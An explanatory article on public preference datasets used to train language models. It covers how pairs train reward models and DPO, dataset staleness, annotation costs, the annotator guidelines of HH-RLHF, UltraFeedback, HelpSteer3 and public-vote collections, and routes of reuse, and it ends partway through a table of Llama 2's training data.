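# Public preference datasets: reuse, staleness and provenance

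## What is a public preference dataset, and why is it reused?

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about answers written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its simplest form, each entry contains a prompt and two answers, and records which answer an annotator judged better. The annotator may be a person or another model. Developers use this data late in training, when a model can already respond to questions, to make its answers more like the ones people prefer. A dataset is public when its makers let others download it, usually from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Two of the best known are HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022 with judgments by people, and UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset with judgments by a model.

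Researchers call such an entry a preference pair and label its two answers "chosen" and "rejected". The pair below and the origins and dates beside it are invented.

| Part | Content | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | My landlord wants to keep my deposit because of a scratched floor. Is that allowed? | A forum user, 2019 |
| Answer A | It depends on whether the scratch counts as normal wear. Ask for an itemised list of deductions and compare it with your photos from the day you moved in. | A language model, 2022 |
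| Answer B | I cannot give legal advice. Please consult a lawyer. | A different model, 2023 |
| Label | A is better | A paid annotator, 2023 |
| Guidelines | Prefer the answer that helps the user most, unless it could cause harm. | The company that ordered the labels, 2022 |
| License | Free to use with attribution | The team that uploaded the file, 2024 |

The guidelines and the license are usually outside the data file, in a paper or on a description page, so people who copy the file can easily leave them behind. Parts of a dataset can also be older than its publication date. A dataset uploaded in 2024 may contain questions from 2019 and labels that follow instructions from 2022.

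Recent work reuses some parts of a preference dataset and generates others afresh. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF. The model in training writes new answers and an openly available model scores them, so that stage of training doesn't use Anthropic's original answers or labels. *RightDiff* (2026) keeps the original prompts and answers and has a large 2026 model write new annotations, each consisting of the differences between the two answers, a checklist for judging them and a verdict. Its pipeline discards any annotation whose verdict contradicts the original label, so all the remaining verdicts agree with the original judgments. Licenses can also differ between parts of a dataset. *PerSPL* (2026), a study of personalised preferences, lists its copy of Chatbot Arena conversations (votes by visitors to a website that compares models) under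 two licenses, one that permits commercial use of the users' prompts and one that does not permit commercial use of the models' answers.

Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer labelled as chosen is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Answer A above, for example, contains no question about where the tenant lives, although the law depends on it. Collectors often let annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to better or worse before training.

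### How a preference pair trains a model

The older route from pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a reward model: a language model with a small added layer that gives an answer a single score. Fitting it requires a rule that connects scores to judgments, and most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

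P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores Answer A at 1.2 and Answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators would pick Answer A about 73 times in 100. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. The annotator picked Answer A, so the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked Answer B, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores harder in the other direction.

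The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. This matters for old data because a reward model fitted to pairs of weak answers learns which weak answer people preferred, but the pairs give no direct evidence of how either would compare with a much stronger one.

Next, the developers train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

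The same paper introduced a shorter route. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers. Its loss is

L(π_θ; π_ref) = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The symbols mean the following.

- L is the loss, the quantity that training lowers.
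- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer (w for winner) and y_l the rejected one (l for loser).
- π_θ is the policy, and θ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability that the policy writes the chosen answer when given the prompt.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.
- β is a positive number that the developers set. A larger β ties the policy more closely to the reference model.
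- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.
- E is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. For any reward r, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The result is the loss above, which uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

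Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the probability for each pair is 0.5. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 6, the expression inside σ is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the probability is again 0.73. But a policy could reach the same value by lowering the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12. The loss would be the same, but the policy would be about one-seventh as likely as before to write the answer that the annotator preferred. Lambert describes this joint decline as a known weakness of the method and says that its practical effect is not well understood.

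### On-policy, off-policy and stale data

Both routes work best when the answers in the data resemble those the model being trained would write. Data is on-policy when its answers came from that model or a closely related one, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means data from the latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models.

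By this definition, a public dataset is off-policy for almost everyone who downloads it, from the day it is released, because other people's models wrote the answers. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they propose first training a reference model to imitate the chosen answers, so that it is closer to the data. Opinion has since shifted on how much the mismatch matters. Lambert reports that developers in late 2024 thought it important to include some answers from the model being trained, while several 2025 projects instead paired a strong model's answers with those of a much weaker model, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

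Staleness is a separate matter, and the word covers two different problems.

A preference dataset can be too old for the model being trained on it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's translation service, defines a dataset as stale if, for a considerable share of pairs, the preferred answer beats the current model's own answer to the same prompt on a few aspects of quality and loses on all the others. The paper distinguishes this from the ordinary off-policy gap, which developers can close by having the current model generate new candidates. New candidates don't improve an old human correction that was inferior to begin with. In the invented pair, a current model would probably ask which country the tenant lives in and explain the rule there, so training it to imitate Answer A would make its answers worse.

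Data can also be too old for the standard, meaning that its labels no longer match people's view of quality or the company's guidelines, though the answers may still be usable. An annotator told to put caution first might have preferred Answer B, but a developer who now sees needless refusals as a fault would want that label reversed. Lambert traces the problem to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which assumes a fixed reward even though human preferences drift. Data that is too old for the standard needs new labels, possibly on the same answers, whereas data that is too old for the model needs better answers.

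### Why researchers reuse datasets

Collecting human judgments is expensive and slow. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a labeling company as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the company first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of them. In the final weeks, a team new to the process may still be paying for comparisons between answers from models it has little confidence in. Buyers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead. According to Lambert, companies probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, and open research groups could not afford even budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

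Estimates of the cost per judgment vary widely. Lambert puts a single human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) uses $1.30, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. That estimate divides $60,000 by the roughly 45,000 samples in the released dataset; dividing by the roughly 39,000 reported in the project's paper gives about $1.55. The $1.30 covers only the annotators' labor, so it is better read as a minimum than as a quoted price. At $1.30 the small contract would buy about 385,000 judgments, and at $10 it would buy 50,000.

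The stock of public human data grows slowly, and the same few collections stay in circulation, partly because of cost and partly because buyers often may not share what they bought. Lambert writes that the default terms of labeling contracts often prohibit open release, sometimes in the fine print. A laboratory can pay for good data and train on it but have no right to publish it. Organizations that own their data also face pressure to reuse it. Dhaipule and colleagues work with Amazon's own corrections of machine translations, and they describe a new round of human editing for every new model as unaffordable in a system that handles millions of text segments a month.

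Researchers also reuse datasets to show that a new training method, rather than better data, produced a gain. The simplest way to do this is to train the new method and its rivals on the same pairs. *PerSPL* does so with four public datasets and the released code of competing methods. Banerjee and colleagues likewise use four public human datasets, including HH-RLHF and a 2020 collection of judgments on summaries, and they test helpfulness on prompts from HH-RLHF. Each paper that reports results on a dataset gives the next team a reason to use it, so continued use is weak evidence that the dataset still suits a current model.

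### Public data in late 2026

Public human data now competes with judgments by models, which cost far less. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two by spending equal sums on each. To make the synthetic data, a small model wrote conversations with two candidate answers, and a larger model compared the candidates 32 times and took a majority vote. Each pair cost one to two cents. They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the helpfulness task, $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. Human data overtook synthetic data only on helpfulness, at $13,000, and for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up.

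These results have a bias that is hard to remove because a language model also judged the final answers, although its verdicts agreed with those of two human checkers nearly as often as the checkers agreed with each other. The study also counts $1.30 for each human-labelled pair, as if the team had commissioned it, but the same file is free to download. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against commissioning human labels on a small budget, but a much weaker one against reusing existing labels.

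Much of the training now relies instead on rewards that a program can check without an annotator, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from the reward-model recipe of 2022 to large-scale training on reasoning in 2025, and then to the 2026 recipes, which train many specialist models and merge them into one. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, checkable rewards form the main stage of reinforcement learning, and RLHF comes later to improve how the model follows instructions and deals with users. Rubrics are a method between checkable rewards and RLHF, in which a model uses a written checklist to judge answers to problems with no single correct solution.

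Preference data is still used in this smaller role, and some of it is public. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments published by NVIDIA, together with a commercially usable subset of 140,000 Arena votes and a synthetic safety dataset. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. By October 2026 NVIDIA was adding to its preference data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions newly collected data in its training blend.

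Only the companies behind the leading closed models know how much human data those models use, and in what proportion to AI feedback. Lambert reports that the industry regards private human data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find AI feedback about as good. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human collections released for models.

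## Who collected the main datasets, and what were the annotators told?

Annotators may have chosen an answer for its accuracy, politeness or brevity, depending on their guidelines, and some had no guidelines. The table below lists the main public datasets in order of release.

The datasets' sizes are hard to compare because collectors count different things, such as pairs, prompts or votes. The pair counts for OpenAI's two older datasets and for OpenAssistant come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The count for PRISM comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which also lists 169,352 comparisons for HH-RLHF. The batches Anthropic itself described add up to about 162,000.

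| Dataset | Collector and year | Size | Annotators | Source of the answers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization comparisons | OpenAI, 2020 | 92,858 pairs | Paid contractors | Mostly summarization models | Choose the better summary |
| WebGPT comparisons | OpenAI, 2021 | 19,578 pairs | Paid contractors | GPT-3 with a web browser | Choose the more useful answer |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic, 2022 | About 162,000 pairs | US crowdworkers | Anthropic's own models | Choose the more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one |
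| Stanford Human Preferences | Stanford, 2023 | About 385,000 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit users | None; users voted on comments |
| Stack Exchange Preferences | Hugging Face, 2023 | Over 10 million questions | Stack Exchange users | Stack Exchange users | None; users voted on answers |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | LAION and volunteers, 2023 | 17,966 pairs | Volunteers | Volunteers | Rank the replies to a message |
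| Chatbot Arena conversations | Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 33,000 conversations | Website visitors | About 20 models | Choose the better of two replies |
| UltraFeedback | Tsinghua University and partners, 2023 | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | 17 models | Score each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects |
| HelpSteer | NVIDIA, 2023 | About 37,000 answers | Trained annotators | An NVIDIA model | Score each answer on five attributes |
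| Nectar | UC Berkeley, 2023 | About 183,000 prompts, seven answers each | GPT-4 | Several models | Rank the seven answers |
| PRISM | A team led from Oxford, 2024 | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 people | 21 models | Rate the replies to one's own message |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | NVIDIA, 2024 | 9,125 pairs | 3–5 trained annotators per pair | Several models | Say which answer is better and by how much |
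| HelpSteer3-Preference | NVIDIA, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 3–5 per pair, over 6,400 in all | 17 models | Say which answer is better and by how much |
| Community Alignment | Meta, 2025 | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in five countries | Models prompted for varied answers | Choose the preferred reply of four |
| Arena text votes | Arena, 2025 | About 140,000 conversations | Website visitors | 53 models | Choose the better reply, call a tie or reject both |
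| CoVal | OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | 18,384 sets of rankings | 1,012 people in 19 countries | OpenAI models | Rank four answers by one's own preference, then by what is best for the world |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | Arena, 2026 | 6,390 pairs | Users of Code Arena | Models that build websites | Choose the better website |

### HH-RLHF: two tasks and no definition of harm

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to test a training method. In the accompanying paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they did not set out to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

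Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two replies to each message, which could come from the same model or from different ones. They picked one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. Anyone training a model on the harmlessness data has to reverse the labels, because the model should avoid the reply that the worker picked.

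A polite refusal can be the better reply in one task and the worse reply in the other, and reward models trained on only one of the tasks did much worse than chance on the other. The red-team conversations also got worse as they went on, because each turn continued from the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could explore bad behavior fully. They came to believe that it made it harder to train a model that is both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers pick the better reply instead.

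Anthropic gave workers fairly detailed guidance on helpfulness. They could open a page of examples that told them to look for the kind of help a friend or a subject expert would give. The page warned them about invented websites and statistics, and described a made-up price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta as "a terrible response". For the harmlessness task, Anthropic asked workers to get the model to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. Workers used their own intuition to decide whether, for example, a racial insult was worse than advice on robbing a bank. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers new suggestions, including counting confident factual errors as harmful. Because Anthropic never defined "harmful" and its suggestions changed during collection, someone who downloads the file today can't look up what the word meant.

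The data came in three batches:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The project's first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best replies, usually out of 16, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models that Anthropic retrained about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all the harmlessness data therefore compares replies from the first and weakest of these models. More than half of the helpfulness data involves some improvement on that model.

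Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. They were told to click near the middle of the scale if both replies were equally good or had serious problems. Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest degree of preference, so the dataset contains few pairs of replies that the annotators found hard to decide between. It gave the remaining comparisons equal weight.

Anthropic recruited a small group of annotators, inviting US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and hiring others through the freelancing site Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic kept the workers who wrote varied, sophisticated messages, because it expected good writers to also be good judges, and did not screen them for the quality of their labels. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators,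 the same as the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Another 28 regular workers answered it. Of the 115 general workers, 82% described themselves as white and none gave an age under 25.

When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the test examples themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this poor, though they suspect the sample was unusually hard. The crowdworkers were particularly weak at judging honesty. They had been told that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Later audits found other kinds of error.

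### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the annotator

UltraFeedback's annotations came from a single model instead of crowdworkers. The group that built it, led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted a larger and more varied dataset than open researchers could afford to commission from people.

UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts came from six existing public collections. ShareGPT, an archive of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, supplied 20,000. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, whose prompts were written largely by models, supplied 10,000 each. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks. Two smaller sets, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, supplied questions that tend to elicit false answers from models.

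For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, a small research model. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a reward model couldn't simply learn to favor that family's writing style, since its large and small models may write alike but differ in ability. The team also put a randomly chosen principle in front of each request, such as an instruction to be truthful, to make the answers differ more. They collected 255,864 answers.

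GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects.

- Instruction-following is whether the answer keeps to the requirements in the prompt.
- Truthfulness is whether it fits the prompt and what is known about the world, without contradicting itself.
- Honesty is whether it expresses uncertainty where the model doesn't know.
- Helpfulness is whether it gives useful and correct information.

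GPT-4 received a written description of what the scores meant for each aspect. It saw all four answers at once, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and had to give reasons for its scores. Four scores for each of 255,864 answers make just over a million, the paper's headline figure.

In a separate step, GPT-4 looked at each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave one overall score. UltraFeedback therefore contains two scores for each answer, the average of the four aspect scores and the overall score. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each version, mixed with the same human datasets, and tested them on WebGPT comparisons that were not in the training data. The model trained with aspect scores picked the human favorite 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with overall scores. They suggest that seeing four answers together made GPT-4 more consistent.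 On the other three test sets, the difference was at most one percentage point.

Averaging can also hide a low score on one aspect. Suppose one answer scores 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty but 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 4 on everything. The first has the higher average, 4.25 to 4, although GPT-4 rated it much less helpful. Anyone who makes a binarized dataset from UltraFeedback has to decide how much each aspect should count, and errors in the scores have since made that decision harder.

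### HelpSteer3-Preference: specialists and filtered disagreement

NVIDIA returned to human annotators but chose and instructed them more carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples, each with a conversation and two possible final answers. The prompts are real messages to chatbots. The coding and non-English prompts come from ShareGPT and date from before April 2023. The rest come from WildChat, a larger archive that ends in April 2024. The answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial use of their output. Some prompts were therefore already about two years old when the dataset came out in March 2025.

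Two companies found the annotators, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

| Part | Samples | Recruited by | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | Standard |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | A relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language |

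Specialists judged about 54% of the samples. All annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but NVIDIA barred them from using language models.

The guidelines first listed the prompts annotators should skip, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, requests for unsafe content, and questions that required knowledge of events after July 2024. An annotator would have skipped the invented question about the landlord's deposit as a request for legal advice. Since NVIDIA also filtered out unsafe prompts beforehand, the dataset offers little guidance on when a model should refuse. That may be why the NVIDIA training mixtures described earlier add a synthetic safety dataset.

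For the remaining prompts, annotators rated each answer on five points and then compared the two. Overall helpfulness mattered most, followed by correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity counted only when answers were otherwise equal, in which case annotators were to slightly prefer the shorter one. The guidelines give the example of a user asking who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that names England but gets both right, because the user asked for the winner. Annotators were to judge correctness as of July 2024, tick a box for any answer that was out of date by then, and usually mark it down.

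Annotators compared the two answers on a six-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also mark both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged each sample independently, and NVIDIA processed their ratings in several steps.

1. It removed any sample that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer.
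2. It kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the rest.
3. It removed the sample if those three scores still differed by more than 2.
4. It averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

If five annotators give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The final label means that the second answer is better, and doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the first. NVIDIA publishes the samples that round to 0 but doesn't train its reward models on them.

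This procedure affects how to read the paper's headline figure for agreement, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

Here O_ij is how often one annotator gave score i and another gave score j to the same sample, and E_ij is how often that would happen if they scored independently. The weight w_ij grows with the square of the distance between the scores, so a disagreement between opposite ends of the scale counts far more than one between neighboring scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

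Wang and colleagues attribute the high value partly to the removal of outlying scores and disputed samples. It would have been lower if NVIDIA had kept all the annotations. It isn't comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF, which is the plain percentage agreement between two groups on unfiltered choices, with no correction for chance. A fairer comparison is with HelpSteer2-Preference, for which NVIDIA used the same filtering and reports 0.878.

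The annotators used the scale differently despite shared guidelines. Verdicts in the three parts run by Scale AI cluster around "better", while those in the part run by Translated cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to take firmer positions, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. Developers who use preference strength in training would also be training on this difference.

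### NVIDIA's three generations of datasets

Wang and colleagues present their dataset as the successor to three generations of general-purpose preference data. They leave out OpenAI's summarization comparisons and the Stanford and Stack Exchange collections, which they regard as limited to one domain.

| Generation | Datasets | Main change | Criticism by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2022 to early 2023 | HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant | Covered general conversation | Weak models, simple prompts, loose control of annotators |
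| Second, late 2023 | UltraFeedback, Nectar, HelpSteer | Used GPT-4 or better-trained people as annotators | English only; GPT-4's own errors and biases |
| Third, late 2024 | Skywork-Preference, HelpSteer2-Preference, INF-ORM-Preference | Combined selected datasets or filtered labels more strictly | English only; little gain in variety |

The scheme is a useful guide to what changed, but its makers are ranking their own work against that of rivals. NVIDIA produced one dataset in each of the last two generations, and the newest HelpSteer is the only dataset in the paper's comparison with top marks in all four columns (quality, diversity, languages and commercial use), all of which NVIDIA had set out to improve. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare Meta's dataset with HH-RLHF and PRISM, and it leads on the number of comparisons, the share of languages other than English, and the balance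 of annotators by age, gender and ethnicity.

A later generation of datasets can also contain older judgments. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference combine pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer2. A dataset's generation number is therefore a poor guide to the age of its labels.

Some of the criticism is better supported. GPT-4 judged answers from a pool that included its own, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that it favors its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. They also cite its 86% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. But elsewhere in the paper they dismiss RewardBench as outdated, partly because GPT-4 had determined some of its correct answers. That would tend to inflate GPT-4's score, so its true accuracy may be below 86%, and the score is a poor measure of UltraFeedback's quality.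 Training results are better evidence for NVIDIA's ranking. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten percentage points above the best earlier result on each.

### Votes and surveys since 2025

Three other projects from 2025 and 2026 asked the public what it preferred, without training people to apply a company's standard.

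Meta created Community Alignment because its researchers thought the answers in existing datasets were too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and put the same everyday questions to 21 language models. People within each country differed widely in the values they wanted an answer to reflect, but the models' English answers were so alike that they matched only 41% of the human preferences. Annotators can't express a preference for a religious answer to a question about grief, for example, if all the answers they are shown are secular.

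Drawing four answers independently from the same model rarely solved this, since on average only 15% of such sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. Models trained on data made this way also learned to follow a given set of values, beating the original model about 70 to 90% of the time. Most models trained on independently drawn answers stayed close to 50%. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of the candidate answers than of what people would think of the trained models.

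Meta hired 3,603 people for the dataset through a labeling company at $28 to $90 an hour. They chose their favorite of four answers, first to a prompt that either they or Meta had written and then to their own follow-up messages. They went through training and attention checks and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Meta kept their disagreements because it wanted to study them, while NVIDIA, which also collected several judgments per sample, treated outlying opinions as noise and removed them.

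Chatbot Arena has collected visitors' votes on anonymous models since 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) published 33,000 conversations from the site's first three months, by which time it had received about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 more, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Visitors write their own prompt, read two replies and vote. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, they can also call a tie or reject both replies, and different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. A model's results therefore depend partly on what its visitors happened to ask.

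Arena voting has since expanded beyond text. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced Arena Webdev Preferences, in which users ask two anonymous models to each build a website and vote for the site they prefer. The researchers kept 6,858 votes and released 6,390 of them. They excluded ties, sites that failed to build, and near-identical pairs. They also required users to have spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites, a check on attention that ordinary Arena text votes don't necessarily include.

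Of the main datasets, OpenAI's public-input dataset asks people to explain themselves the most. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote the prompts itself, with its own principles in mind, and all participants had to read English. Some of the answers were already out of date when the dataset was released because they predated a change in how OpenAI's models handle risky requests.

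Participants ranked the answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. The two rankings can differ sharply. On whether people should stop eating beef, one participant ranked an answer about beef's place in cultural traditions first by personal preference and last by what would be best for the world.

In January 2026 OpenAI added the participants' own criteria under the name CoVal. People rated six suggested criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add others (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The annotators wrote the guidelines themselves, and they sometimes disagreed. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include the Islamic context.

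### What "better" meant to different annotators

The invented pair about the landlord's deposit helps show how far these standards differ. Answer A gives practical advice, while Answer B declines and recommends a lawyer.

An Anthropic crowdworker on the helpfulness task would probably have picked A as more helpful. But under the instructions, the model was also supposed to be humble about important questions and suggest an expert, so a reply that combined A and B would have done better than either. GPT-4, scoring for UltraFeedback, could have given B high scores for truthfulness and honesty and a low score for helpfulness, and the result would have depended on how the developer combined them. NVIDIA's specialists would have skipped the question because it was outside their remit. For a question within their remit, they would have looked up the facts and worked down a list of priorities.

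Forum users vote on individual posts for their own reasons, such as usefulness, wit or agreement, and most of them don't have the problem being discussed. Researchers infer preferences between posts from the vote totals. Because older posts have had more time to collect votes, the Stanford dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than its rival and has a higher score. The Stack Exchange dataset also gives credit to the answer that the asker accepted. Arena visitors judge replies to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but they aren't required to check whether the winning reply is true.

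Developers often pool such labels as if they all meant the same thing. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture that added Anthropic's helpfulness data, OpenAI's summaries and Stanford's dataset of forum votes. They measured how often each model picked the answer that people had preferred.

| Test data | In the mixture? | UltraFeedback alone | Mixture |
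|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | Yes | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford forum votes | Yes | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT comparisons | No | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The paper presents the last row as proof that UltraFeedback's judgments transfer well to new data. The table also suggests a weakness in the mixture, since adding three groups of human annotators helped the model predict those groups but did almost nothing for a fourth. Some of the gain must come from familiarity with the topics and format, because summaries are very different from forum comments, and this experiment can't separate that effect from a difference in standards.

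## How often are the same datasets reused, and by which routes?

No one can count every reuse of a public preference dataset, because many developers don't say what they trained on. But reports on open models show that several datasets from 2022 and 2023 are still in use in 2026, though often only for their prompts. Reward models also draw on a small pool of base models and training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

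Developers reuse preference data by five routes.

- They train directly on the original prompts, answers and labels. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on a cleaned, binarized copy of UltraFeedback.
- They keep the prompts and generate new answers. For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, took 32,778 prompts from UltraFeedback and replaced the answers.
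- They merge datasets. Liu and colleagues combined pairs from more than 40 public sources.
- They train a reward model on old pairs and use it to score new answers. The Swiss team behind *Apertus* (2025) did this with a reward model from Liu and colleagues.
- They test models on the data. PPE Preference, a 2024 test for reward models, consists of 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

Writing new answers to old prompts reuses the prompts but not the preference judgments. When a reward model trained on an older dataset scores new data, the old judgments affect the new scores even if none of the old prompts remain.

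### Llama 2, Zephyr and Tülu

Meta merged public and private data for its 2023 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) lists these comparisons:

| Dataset | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 122,387 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 43,966 |
| OpenAI summaries | 176,625 |
| WebGPT | 13,333 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 |

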